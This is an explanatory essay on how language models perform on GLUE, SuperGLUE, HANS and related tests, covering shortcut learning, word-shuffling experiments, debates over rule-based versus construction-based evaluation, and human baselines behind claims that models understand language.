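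However, accuracy on HANS's subject-object exchanges ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. It ranged from 4% to 76% on sentences with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors". The copies varied less on the other two shortcuts. Even the best got only 14% right where the subsequence shortcut fails and 24% where the constituent shortcut fails.

This is perhaps the most direct evidence against inferring a rule from a score. A copy that always ignored the difference between subject and object had almost the same MNLI score as one that usually took it into account. The result also weakens broad claims about what BERT can't do, since the original copy's score of zero on these exchanges was well below average.

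McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end at many different solutions that fit MNLI about equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a copy reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. They found that the copies that did well on the word-overlap cases and those that did badly formed two separate groups. Gradually changing one copy's parameters into another's causes no large rise in error when both copies are in the same group, but it does when they are in different groups. More fine-tuning on MNLI would therefore not necessarily turn a word-matching copy into one that uses grammar.

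### Shuffling the words

HANS uses artificial sentences to isolate a few rules. A cruder test scrambles GLUE's own sentences. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on GLUE's tasks, then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. They used only examples that the model had labeled correctly before the shuffling, and balanced the two labels so that guessing would be right half the time.

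From the accuracy *p* after shuffling, they calculated a sensitivity score:

*s* = (100 − *p*) / (100 − 50).

A score of 0 means shuffling changes none of the answers, and a score of 1 means it reduces the model's accuracy to chance. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Task | Still correct after shuffling | Sensitivity | Still correct after exchanging two nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7% | 0.99 | 71.8% |
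| RTE | 75.7% | 0.49 | 85.9% |
| QQP | 83.2% | 0.34 | 86.9% |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 0.32 | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | 84.0% | 0.32 | 97.8% |
| QNLI | 89.4% | 0.21 | 94.3% |

Pham and colleagues report that 75% to 90% of correct answers on the last five tasks stayed correct after the words were shuffled. This range makes the models look somewhat less sensitive to word order than they were, because guessing would still get half of those answers right. On RTE, shuffling removed about half of the models' advantage over chance.

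They also argue that a reader who truly understood language would refuse to label a shuffled sentence, or would do no better than chance if forced to choose. That standard seems too strict, because most people would guess that the reviewer liked the movie from one of their shuffled reviews, "the film thrilling performances are 's". Ordinary text is redundant, so a reader can often recover the meaning when some information is missing.

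The models trained on CoLA fell to chance because they correctly called almost every shuffled sentence unacceptable. The experiment kept the labels of the original sentences, so it marked these answers wrong whenever the original was acceptable. The same three pretrained models can therefore detect scrambled word order when a task requires it. Their results on the other tasks mainly show that the words, regardless of order, are often enough to predict the labels.

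Swapping two nouns is a better test, because the sentence usually stays readable but may change its meaning. In Pham and colleagues' example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" becomes "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On QQP, the models kept 86.9% of their answers after such swaps, and some of those answers were surely wrong. On SST-2, though, keeping the label is usually right, since a reviewer's opinion rarely depends on the order of two nouns.

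Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled the words in both sentences of MNLI's development pairs, making 100 versions of each pair. For pairs RoBERTa had labeled correctly in their normal order, it also gave the right label to an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions. It labeled at least one version correctly for 98.7% of the pairs, but this result is less informative because random guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

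Two experts in NLI got only 58% and 38% right on a sample of shuffled pairs. The researchers had selected only pairs that RoBERTa had labeled correctly, so the comparison is poor evidence that RoBERTa reads scrambled text better than people do.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one shuffled version that the model labeled correctly fell to 32.8%, about what would be expected if it gave every shuffled pair the same label. Accuracy on normal pairs rose slightly, from 90.5% to 90.8%. RoBERTa could already distinguish shuffled from normal text, or could easily learn to, but ordinary training on MNLI never penalized it for treating them alike.

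### Pretraining on shuffled text

The models in those experiments had learned from billions of words in normal order before the shuffling. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the pretraining text instead. They trained a small version of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after moving every word in each sentence out of its original position. Such a model can still learn which words tend to occur together. They then fine-tuned it on GLUE's tasks with normal sentences and compared it with a model pretrained on normal text.

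| Test | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 |
| MNLI, matched | 86.1 | 82.6 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 |
| CoLA | 52.5 | 31.1 |
| Choosing the right verb form in Wikipedia sentences | 91.2 | 59.0 |

CoLA's scores varied greatly between runs, so its gap is uncertain. Shuffling lowered scores by an average of only 3.3 points across the accuracy-scored tasks and PAWS, a paraphrase test outside GLUE. That is more than MT-DNN's 2.2-point leaderboard lead over BERT, but it is small for a model that never saw a normal sentence in pretraining. A model pretrained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which also removes information about which words occur together, did about 18 points worse than the normal one.

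The last row comes from a test without fine-tuning, in which the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb when another noun stands between the verb and its subject. The shuffled model scored 32 points lower, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. So a model that is poor at subject-verb agreement before fine-tuning can later score almost as well on most of GLUE as one that is good at it. High scores on those tasks are therefore weak evidence that pretraining taught a model the agreement rule.

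The shuffled model may have learned some word order during fine-tuning. When Sinha, Jia and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples as well, accuracy dropped only slightly on QQP and QNLI but noticeably on the other tasks. They suggest that either the tasks are too easy to test knowledge of grammar, or people depend on word order less than linguists suppose and infer much of a sentence's meaning from what they know about the world.

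Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled models kept some information about word order. They trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's vectors, which of two words came first in a normal sentence. The classifier was right about 80% of the time with the normal model, between 65% and 72% with the shuffled one, and about half the time with a model that had no way to represent position.

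Part of the explanation is that RoBERTa divides rare words into pieces. Sinha, Jia and colleagues shuffled whole words before this step, so the pieces of each word stayed in order and the model could learn that neighboring positions matter. In short sentences, shuffling also leaves some neighboring words next to each other by chance.

Ravishankar and colleagues then tried harder tasks. On two SuperGLUE tasks, pretraining on text with shuffled words lowered scores by an average of 1.75 points, about as much as on GLUE. On a larger group of tasks that included reading comprehension and Winograd schemas, it lowered them by 8.1 points. Two of the largest drops were on WinoGrande and ReCoRD, whose creators had filtered out examples with obvious cues. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", for instance, a model has to know who explained the theory to whom before it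 can work out who "he" is. Sinha, Jia and colleagues' first interpretation seems at least partly right, because word order mattered more on tasks that were harder to solve without it.

### Newer models

In 2020, Lifu Tu and colleagues found that larger pretrained models scored higher on HANS, and they attributed this to the models being better at learning from the few counterexamples in MNLI.

Small fine-tuned models still fail when shortcuts give the wrong answer. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, after ordinary training, is right on about 10% of examples where the lexical overlap shortcut fails, 1% where the subsequence shortcut fails and 5% where the constituent shortcut fails. Among the methods of discouraging shortcuts that kept accuracy on entailments high, the most successful raised these figures to 55%, 19% and 35%. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes fine-tuned models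 that answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS, although only half of the pairs are entailments. Giving the models a graph of each sentence's meaning instead of its text raised that figure to 98.3%.

Most people now give large language models instructions instead of fine-tuning them on MNLI, so these models have less chance to learn the dataset's shortcuts from its labels. The strongest models of late 2026 can almost certainly work out who paid whom in a HANS sentence, but they could still get some MNLI labels right from partial information.

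*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests this by deleting all the nouns or all the verbs from NLI pairs and measuring how much of a model's advantage over chance remains. GPT-4o, for example, got 81.5% of normal MNLI pairs right, about 48 points above chance. When the nouns were deleted, it kept 56% of that advantage, for an accuracy of about 60%.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | Advantage kept without nouns | Advantage kept without verbs | ANLI accuracy | Advantage kept without nouns |
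|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 64% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 50% | 63.6% | 23% |

The figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro include a correction for the models' tendency to favor one answer when words are missing. Without it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would appear to keep 22% of its advantage on MNLI instead of 49%. The correction wasn't possible for Mistral Large 3, so its lower figures may partly reflect this tendency.

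A model can't be applying a rule about who did what to whom when all the nouns are gone. It may still apply such a rule when the nouns are there, so these results, like the shuffling experiments, are better evidence of what MNLI requires than of how the models read complete sentences. Memorization could also have helped, because MNLI has been public since 2017 and a model may recognize a pair from a fragment. But ANLI has been public for years too, and the models kept only about a quarter of their advantage on it. This suggests that surface cues, or at least words other than nouns, account for more of the correct answers on MNLI.

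## Whether tests of rules misjudge a model's command of language

The experiments on shortcuts penalize a model for failing to follow a rule. Weissweiler and colleagues think this is sometimes unfair, because people don't follow such rules either.

### From rules to humanlike failures

According to Weissweiler and colleagues, several kinds of test are based on the assumption that language consists of rules. These include yes-or-no judgments of grammaticality, NLI, the translation of sentences into logic, and tests of new combinations such as COGS. When early language models did badly on these tests, some researchers concluded that the models only imitated surface patterns. McCurdy and colleagues surveyed 79 researchers in natural language processing in 2024, and 87% thought that language models were not compositional enough, meaning not good enough at working out what a sentence means from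 its words and the way they combine. About 39% thought that explicit symbolic rules were necessary.

People often depart from the rules. By a simple rule, a green X is an X that is green. But the color called Cambridge blue is green, and a green card matters because it gives its holder the right to live in the United States. People may not read even a new phrase literally. If they learn that a "flam" is some kind of event, Weissweiler and colleagues expect them to take a "green flam" for an eco-friendly one, though this is a prediction and not an experimental result.

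In logic, "The boy is depressed" and "The boy is not depressed" contradict each other. But listeners understand "The boy is depressed but he is not DEPRESSED" to mean that he is somewhat depressed, but not severely. "If it snows, it snows" is true whatever the weather, so logically it conveys no information, but people use it to mean that there is no point in worrying.

"X is the new Y" is hard to capture with rules for a different reason. A translation into logic would presumably make "Orange is the new black" equivalent to "Black is the old orange", but the second sentence doesn't normally mean that orange has come into fashion. Rules can also allow sentences that sound wrong to most speakers. "Explain them the problem" has the same form as "Tell them the problem", but most speakers say "Explain the problem to them".

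A model that departs from a rule in the same way people do is behaving like a person. Weissweiler and colleagues therefore suggest that such failures "may be a feature rather than a bug", and that a test that counts them as errors underestimates the model. The same test can overestimate a model that applies every rule of syntax and logic but doesn't know that "think twice" means to hesitate. By one estimate, people know tens of thousands of phrases like that.

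Their alternative is the view of language as a network of constructions. It differs from the rule-based view in several ways:

| | Rules | Constructions |
|---|---|---|
| What can fill an open slot | anything of the right category | only what also fits restrictions on meaning, sound or context ("calmer" but not "benter") |
| Frequency | makes no difference | affects learning (Turkish children learn the passive earlier than English-speaking ones, because they hear it more) |
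| Form and meaning | syntax builds the sentence and semantics interprets it | speakers learn both together |
| Particular words | belong in the dictionary | can be part of a productive pattern ("He charmed his **way** into the meeting") |
| Organization | a list | a network in which general patterns exist alongside familiar examples of them |

The paper's claim about rules became weaker between versions. An earlier abstract, which the ACL Anthology (an online archive of papers in the field) still displays, says that natural languages "are not based on rules". The published abstract says that they "are not based on neatly separable, compositional rules". The published paper also allows that a language may contain some categorical rules, which it treats as fully abstract constructions. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it does less to discredit any particular test, because if some patterns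 are fully general, whether a test of a rule is fair depends on the rule.

### Checking a failure against people

People ignore some rules too, but a model's failure is humanlike only if people give the same wrong answers to the same questions. People did not share BERT's pattern of errors on HANS, and they found WNLI easy, while the 2018 baselines could not beat a constant guess on it. Construction grammarians therefore have as much reason as anyone else to call these failures weaknesses.

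The argument fits CoLA better, because the linguistics students who checked its labels disagreed with some of them, and a model that gave the students' answers would lose points. It also fits the 80 sentences that Dentella and colleagues used, since many of their participants accepted sentences labeled "ungrammatical".

Some of the counterexamples are weaker evidence against rules than they seem. Dasgupta and colleagues tested models on the rule that if X is more Y than Z, then Z is less Y than X, whatever the words are. Weissweiler and colleagues object that nobody would go from "Anne is more cheerful than careful" to "Careful is less cheerful than Anne". But "careful" is an adjective here, and the rule concerns comparisons between two people or things. A rule that accepts only names and noun phrases for X and Z is still a rule in their sense, and this example doesn't contradict it.

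They also imagine someone saying "Anne is higher than Bob and Bob is higher than Anne". Listeners would suppose that Bob had climbed past her in the meantime, or that Bob had been smoking. That seems right, but listeners presumably look for such an explanation because they notice that the two halves can't both be true in the ordinary sense. The same goes for the boy who is depressed but not DEPRESSED. The philosopher H. P. Grice, whom Weissweiler and colleagues cite, held that people assume a speaker is trying to be helpful and use this assumption to work out what the speaker meant from what the speaker said. On that account, listeners need the rule about contradiction to know when to look for another meaning.

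The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on who is right about this. Weissweiler and colleagues want researchers to use natural sentences, vary the context and let people give graded answers. The example they want others to follow is NOPE, a dataset that Parrish and colleagues built in 2021 to test presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. "Ana stopped smoking", for instance, takes for granted that Ana used to smoke. NOPE covers ten constructions that trigger presuppositions, with at least 100 examples of each based on real text. Each example comes with the two sentences before it, and the human raters could use their background knowledge and choose a point on a scale. NOPE is an inference test too, so their objection must be to tests that leave out the context and force a single label on each pair, not to NLI as such.

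### How much of GLUE tests rules

Weissweiler and colleagues write that tasks presuming rules "made up more than half of the GLUE benchmark". GLUE has no semantic parsing and nothing like COGS, so the claim depends on counting CoLA and all four inference tasks, which make up five of GLUE's nine tasks.

Two of those five, QNLI and WNLI, are doubtful. QNLI is connected with entailment mostly by its format. WNLI is an even stranger example of a rule-based task, because Levesque designed the original schemas so that no rule of grammar would solve them. Changing "large" to "small" in the sentence about the trophy changes the answer but not the structure. Without these two tasks, the count falls to three of nine (CoLA, MNLI and RTE). The paper's statement therefore holds for the tasks' format but not for what they test.

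The source of the labels also matters more than the count. A label can come from a theory that fixes the right answer in advance, or from human judgments that theories have to explain. A model's answer that differs from a human judgment differs from what people think, but if it differs from a label set by a theory, the theory may be wrong.

| Test | Part of GLUE's score? | What fixes the label | Theory or people? |
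|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | yes | the majority of five crowd workers | people |
| RTE | yes | annotators' views of what a reader would infer | people |
| QNLI | yes | where annotators found the answer | people |
| WNLI | yes | the referent that the writer intended | people |
| CoLA | yes | marks in linguistics publications | both |
| GLUE's diagnostic set | no | experts' judgments of examples that illustrate chosen phenomena | mostly people |
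| BLiMP | no | linguists' templates, which crowd workers checked | both |
| COGS | no | a grammar and the logical formulas that go with it | theory |

Of the tasks that count toward GLUE's score, CoLA comes closest to relying on a linguistic theory, but linguists still label its sentences partly by whether they sound acceptable. The correct answers in COGS don't depend on speakers' judgments.

MNLI's premises come from real speech and writing, and crowd workers wrote its hypotheses freely. Weissweiler and colleagues therefore misdescribe it when they give it as an example of a dataset whose sentences come from templates with interchangeable words. That description fits HANS, BLiMP and COGS.

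Labels with only two or three values don't imply a rule. GLUE's labels do discard information about degree and about disagreement between readers, which is a fair complaint, but someone who thinks grammaticality is a matter of degree could still publish a dataset with a cutoff.

### The case for testing rules

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known argument for rules. They pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "The girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. It is easy to explain if people store words separately and combine them by a rule, because both sentences need the same words and the same rule. A network that learns associations could in principle master one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that anyone who offered such a network as a model of the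 mind had to explain why people who understand one sentence also understand the other.

This explanation works only if each word contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it appears. Weissweiler and colleagues reply that "love" suggests quite different things in "Mosquitoes love the girl" and "The girl loves mosquitoes". They also point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves were uncertain how compositional natural languages are.

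A related argument is that people agree on what new sentences mean, so there must be rules that determine the meaning. Weissweiler and colleagues answer that people also agree on what someone is pointing at, and they work that out from the situation. This is a good answer to the argument from agreement, but it does not address systematicity. A reader can work out from context what sort of love a mosquito feels, but who loves whom depends on word order, and this works the same way whether the sentence is about mosquitoes, girls or something whose name the reader learned a minute ago.

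A construction could account for this as well. Speakers might learn a pattern with one slot for whoever does the loving and another for whoever is loved. If these slots accept almost any noun, the pattern accounts for nearly everything the rule did. In such cases, the two theories would predict much the same behavior from a model, so a test such as HANS is fair under both.

Early evidence about neural networks partly supported both positions. The review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) concludes that deep networks could make subtle generalizations that depended on grammar, but did not rely on systematic rules for combining meanings.

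Some uses of language require a strict reading, regardless of how people usually read. Suppose a leaflet says "Do not give this medicine to anyone who takes a blood thinner", and a patient takes a blood thinner with an unfamiliar name. A program that reads the leaflet has to conclude that the patient can't have the medicine. Tired or hurried people sometimes miss this, and a program that missed it equally often would be humanlike but unsuitable for a hospital. Agreement with people is a reasonable way to test whether a model uses language as they do, but a model that reads drug leaflets or contracts is better judged by whether it interprets "no", "all" and "at most" correctly.

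Weissweiler and colleagues accept that rule-based tests can be useful for languages with little text and for models too limited to handle anything richer. They also accept that people and newer models can follow a rule when a task requires it.

One of Weissweiler and colleagues' examples is the "reversal curse", a finding by Berglund and colleagues that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't produce "B is A". Weissweiler and colleagues respond that ordinary sentences are seldom reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". That is true, but someone who knows that the capital of Peru is Lima should still be able to name the country whose capital is Lima. They also cite a 2025 result that is stronger evidence in the models' favor. When Lampinen and colleagues put Berglund's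 data into the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, answered every question correctly. So the model could reverse statements in its prompt, and the difficulty lay in retrieving facts from training.

### What a model's success implies about rules

Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, argues that a network with no built-in grammar can handle English well without this showing that English has no rules. The same networks also learn to write computer code, and the syntax of a programming language does consist of rules, which its designers write down, often in a notation that John Backus of IBM developed under the influence of Chomsky's grammars. Since a network's success at Python is clearly not evidence against rules in Python, the same kind of success at English is not evidence against rules there.

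The argument is right that a learner can pick up a rule-governed system without anyone building the rules in. But it gives no positive reason to believe that English has rules, since nobody designed English from a written grammar. It also doesn't address most of Weissweiler and colleagues' case. They mention the fluency of language models, but their main evidence is how people interpret phrases like "green card".

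The question came up again in a larger exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints other researchers' commentaries alongside its main articles. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) seek a middle position. Mahowald is also one of the three people who made the argument about GLUE. They think language models show that a system can learn a great deal of grammar from gradient patterns in the language it encounters, but don't replace linguistic theory.

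Futrell and Mahowald draw some of their evidence from tests of rules. They report results for GPT-2 on minimal pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" in place of "are". The model favored the correct verb in all but a few cases. A model that only counts sequences of up to four words couldn't do this, because the verb is too far from "keys".

People produce the right verb in about 85% of these sentences. A model that made no mistakes would therefore follow the rule more closely than people do, which illustrates the concern Weissweiler and colleagues raise. But even researchers who favor a gradient view of language evidently find a test of a strict rule informative.

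Twenty-five commentaries accompanied the article. Bolhuis and colleagues called language models "useless for linguistics", arguing that they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the models pick up statistical regularities but "do not infer grammar the way humans do". Lupyan disagreed with both, arguing that the models work and have learned to use language. Rawski and Heinz called the article's centrism "an illusion", and Howitt and Lidz thought the article really sided with people who consider linguistic theory obsolete.

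In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald trace much of the opposition to the argument that language models can't capture grammar because they learn statistics from strings of words. The argument relies on Chomsky's 1957 demonstration that simple statistics over such strings can't capture grammar. Futrell and Mahowald reject the conclusion because a system that learns from strings may still represent more than strings. Children also start from a stream of sound, not from diagrams of sentence structure. A probabilistic system can also be hierarchical, since some grammars build a tree for each sentence and give it a probability.

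Experiments can test whether models learn such structure, but early results can mislead. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions. The networks learned a rule based on word order, although the correct rule depends on sentence structure. Ahuja and colleagues later used the same training data with a different, more realistic training objective, and their models learned the structural rule. The first result therefore showed a limit of one way of training networks rather than of networks in general.

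Futrell and Mahowald's dispute with Murphy and colleagues is closest to the argument about unfair tests. In one of Murphy and colleagues' prompts, a model had to imagine that "glart" could refer both to a group of aliens and to the act of pleasing, and then decide whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, weren't sure of the answer. They tried the prompt on Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had intended and added a sensible caveat about how the new verb might work. They admit that a single prompt is weak evidence. Their main objection is that a person can know a language without being able to solve puzzles about it, so failing the puzzle wouldn't show that a model lacked grammar.

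Resnik, and Nair and Phillips, made the more limited criticism that a model may match human behavior and still work quite differently inside, so agreement between the two doesn't reveal how people process sentences. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the differences are important, but think researchers can use artificial networks to form hypotheses about the brain, as they have in research on vision.

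Futrell and Mahowald's reply is less partisan about rules than some of the critics feared. They consider the success of language models compatible with generative linguistics and also a success for usage-based theories. If they are right, a model's GLUE score doesn't count for or against rules.

### Tests built on constructions

Researchers have started to build the kind of test that a construction grammarian would ask for. *From Form to Function* (Bonial, Pellegrin and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoGS-NLI, which is unrelated to COGS and has 1,500 inference pairs based on about 500 sentences from a corpus of ten English constructions. For example, the premise "I had brushed my hair smooth" entails "I had smooth hair because I brushed it", although no single word in the premise means that the brushing caused the smoothness. That meaning comes from the pattern, which linguists call the resultative.

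They tested two OpenAI models on 391 of the pairs, with up to three sets of worked examples in the prompt. The examples came from either CoGS-NLI or SNLI, the corpus of photo captions.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| none | 74% | 89% |
| three from CoGS-NLI | 83% | 94% |
| three from SNLI | 69% | 90% |

Examples with the relevant constructions helped both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but ordinary inference examples made GPT-3.5 worse. GPT-4o already scored 89% without examples, so a model from 2024 had little trouble with these constructions.

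It is less clear that the score measures knowledge of constructions. In one pair, the premise is that 23 people "frantically scrambled" to the back of a submarine, and the hypothesis is that they were calm. A model can label this pair a contradiction by comparing "frantically" with "calm", without understanding the motion construction that the pair is supposed to test. Bonial and colleagues point this out themselves and add that the usual NLI shortcuts may work on their data too.

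Three annotators checked 441 of the pairs and agreed with the original label between 71% and 80% of the time. A researcher then reworded the hypotheses that had caused disagreement, and agreement on the new versions reached 89%. The rewording made the labels cleaner, but it removed cases where competent readers differ, which Weissweiler and colleagues want tests to keep. Some debatable cases probably remain. For "Constance squeezed her way down the platform looking for the first-class carriages", the official answer is that she did not wait in line for them. GPT-4o chose "neutral", and a reader who thinks she may have joined a line afterward would agree.

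Scivetti and colleagues have since written pairs that target the meaning of each construction more precisely, but they returned to templates to do so. Bonial and colleagues warn that the regular wording may make the task easier. Templates remove the clues in natural sentences that are unrelated to the construction, but they add regularities of their own. Test writers face this trade-off whether they start from a theory of constructions or a theory of rules.

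Other tests measure whether a model can recognize a construction. In work that Bonial and colleagues summarize, BERT could distinguish sentences that contained a given construction from those that did not. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse at this when the construction contained fewer fixed words. These tests depend on a theory more than MNLI does. Most speakers have never heard of the resultative, so construction grammarians determine the right answer, just as the designers of Universal Dependencies determine the right parse in that scheme.

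Models can also recognize a construction without understanding it. Zhou and colleagues used sentences such as "It was so heavy that it fell", where the weight caused the fall. "She was so happy that she won" has nearly the same form, but the winning caused the happiness. Models could distinguish the two patterns but did poorly on questions about what followed from them. Scivetti and colleagues found that smaller language models were sensitive to the form of "let alone" but showed no sensitivity to its meaning. These are failures by the standards of construction grammar itself, so an unrealistic demand for rules can't explain them.

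Earlier experiments showed that constructions influence which words RoBERTa predicts, but RoBERTa was trained on far more text than any child hears. In *BabyLM’s First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) used the same methods on models trained on amounts closer to what a child hears, and report evidence that these models also learn constructions.

Misra and Mahowald trained models on text from which they had removed every example of a rare pattern, as in "a beautiful five days", where "a" unexpectedly goes with a plural. The models still learned something about the pattern, apparently from related ones that remained. The network view, in which constructions support one another, predicts this result. A defender of rules could reply that the models had formed a general rule from the related cases. Neither side can explain the result as memory of the removed phrases, because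 the experimenters controlled what the models had read.

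## From a high score to a claim of understanding

A GLUE score is hard to interpret without a human score on the same test. In 2018, GLUE had a human score only for its diagnostic set, so researchers could rank models on the nine main tasks but couldn't tell how much room was left for improvement.

### The human baseline

Nangia and Bowman measured human performance on GLUE in May 2019 for *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowd workers with no expertise in language. For each task, workers read brief instructions and practiced on 20 examples. They needed to get at least 65% of these right to go on to the test, but this was a weak filter because they could change their answers after seeing the correct labels. Nangia and Bowman then collected five answers for each of 500 test examples per task (145 for WNLI) and scored the majority answer, or the average rating for STS-B.

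The workers scored 87.1 overall. The table compares their scores with those of BERT and the version of MT-DNN that led the leaderboard at the time. For tasks with two metrics or two test sets, it gives the mean score.

| Task | People | BERT | MT-DNN, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | 83.55 | 87.35 | 89.65 |
| STS-B | 92.65 | 87.05 | 89.25 |
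| QQP | 69.95 | 80.7 | 81.15 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.65 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| **Average** | **87.1** | **80.5** | **83.9** |

People beat both BERT and MT-DNN on six of the nine tasks. Their largest lead was 30.8 points, on WNLI. Their next largest was on RTE, where they scored 23.5 points higher than BERT and 8.5 points higher than MT-DNN. On QQP, they scored about 11 points lower than both models.

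The QQP result probably reflects the labels more than people's reading ability. In one pair labeled as having the same meaning, the first question is how to prepare for a job interview and the second is how to prepare for a *first* job interview. In a pair labeled as having different meanings, one question is about free university education for Indians in European countries and the other is about free education for Indian students in any country. Nangia and Bowman couldn't write concise instructions that matched such labels. BERT could learn the pattern from 364,000 training pairs, while the workers had only 20. When BERT had only 1,000 pairs, it did worse on QQP than people did.

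On the examples where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, which widened the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. This selection favors people, since it removes the examples they disagreed on. But BERT's score also rose by three points, so some of the removed examples were probably badly labeled or hard for both people and BERT.

Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative because people with more training would probably do better. The linguistics students in the original CoLA study scored 71.3, about five points above the crowd workers. A model that scores 87.1 has matched briefly trained non-experts, but careful readers who know the task would be harder to match.

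On May 24, 2019, the best model's score was 83.9. By early July, little more than a year after GLUE's release, XLNet had reached 88.4. *SuperGLUE* notes that the best system was ahead of people on only four of the nine tasks. Much of its lead over people may have come from QQP, the duplicate-question task. MT-DNN beat people by 11.2 points on QQP. A model that matched it there would gain 11.2 / 9 ≈ 1.2 points over people in the overall score, and XLNet's overall lead was 1.3 points.

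### A harder successor

Wang and colleagues had launched SuperGLUE in May 2019, when this was already likely. They kept the two hardest GLUE tasks, RTE and the Winograd schemas, and dropped the other seven. Their public call for new tasks brought in about 30 proposals.

SuperGLUE tested suitable candidate tasks on both BERT and crowd workers. It rejected a task if people needed extensive training to do it, or if BERT was already close to the human score. It excluded PAWS, a paraphrase test, because BERT got 91.9% right and the workers got 84%.

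*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) lists the scores of the five leading systems in 2023. The last column below gives the best of the five scores on each task, using one metric throughout.

| Task | What a model has to do | People | Best of five systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 |
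| CB | judge whether a writer is committed to a claim | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA | choose the likelier cause or effect | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | mark each proposed answer about a paragraph as true or false | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | fill in a missing name in a statement about a news story | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE | judge entailment | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.7 |
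| WSC | judge whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 100.0 | 98.6 |

The overall human baseline was 89.8. The baselines for four tasks came from earlier studies. For the others, Wang and colleagues again took the majority answer of five crowd workers, on 100 examples per task or, for WSC, on the whole test set. Their best BERT baseline scored 71.5. Part of the 18-point gap came from how they selected the tasks. They had excluded tasks that BERT did well, so the gap doesn't measure how far BERT was from people in general.

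Models also closed this gap in under two years. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, gives a score of 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa, but cautions that only the average score had passed the human average. By June 2023 the top score was 91.3.

SuperGLUE has longer texts and more varied questions than GLUE. It also leaves out CoLA, and with it the assumption that every sentence is either grammatical or not. Most of GLUE's other assumptions remain. Every task still counts equally, every item has a fixed answer that a program can check, and all the text is written English.

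For CB, people originally rated, on a seven-point scale, how certain a writer or speaker was that a statement was true. SuperGLUE reduces these ratings to three labels and uses only examples with more than 80% agreement. This makes the labels cleaner, but the task no longer covers cases where readers differ.

### Two premises and a conclusion

A claim that a high-scoring model understands language would need an argument like this:

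1. The tasks require an understanding of language.
2. The model does as well on them as people do.
3. Therefore, the model understands language.

Researchers rarely say outright that a high score shows understanding, but in January 2021 Microsoft announced that DeBERTa's SuperGLUE score marked "an important milestone toward general AI". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) cites this claim as an example of how companies use such scores.

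The first premise is more or less true of people, who have to read an RTE passage to judge what follows from it. A model may have other ways to find the label, as the experiments with shortcuts showed. Declerck and colleagues give an example from question answering. In 2018, Kaushik and Lipton found that several systems meant to draw answers from a passage were choosing among candidates from stored knowledge, without using the passage. None of the papers that introduced these systems had considered that possibility.

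Overlap between training and test data can have a similar effect. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the language model BART got 76% right in some cases, but less than 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training examples. Whether a task requires understanding therefore depends on the dataset and on the model's training data.

Declerck and colleagues mainly dispute the second premise. People and models rarely answered the same SuperGLUE questions. For BoolQ, the human score of 89% comes from 100 of the 3,245 test items. The standard error is therefore √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 3.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 95%. The best model's score of 92.4% falls within that interval.

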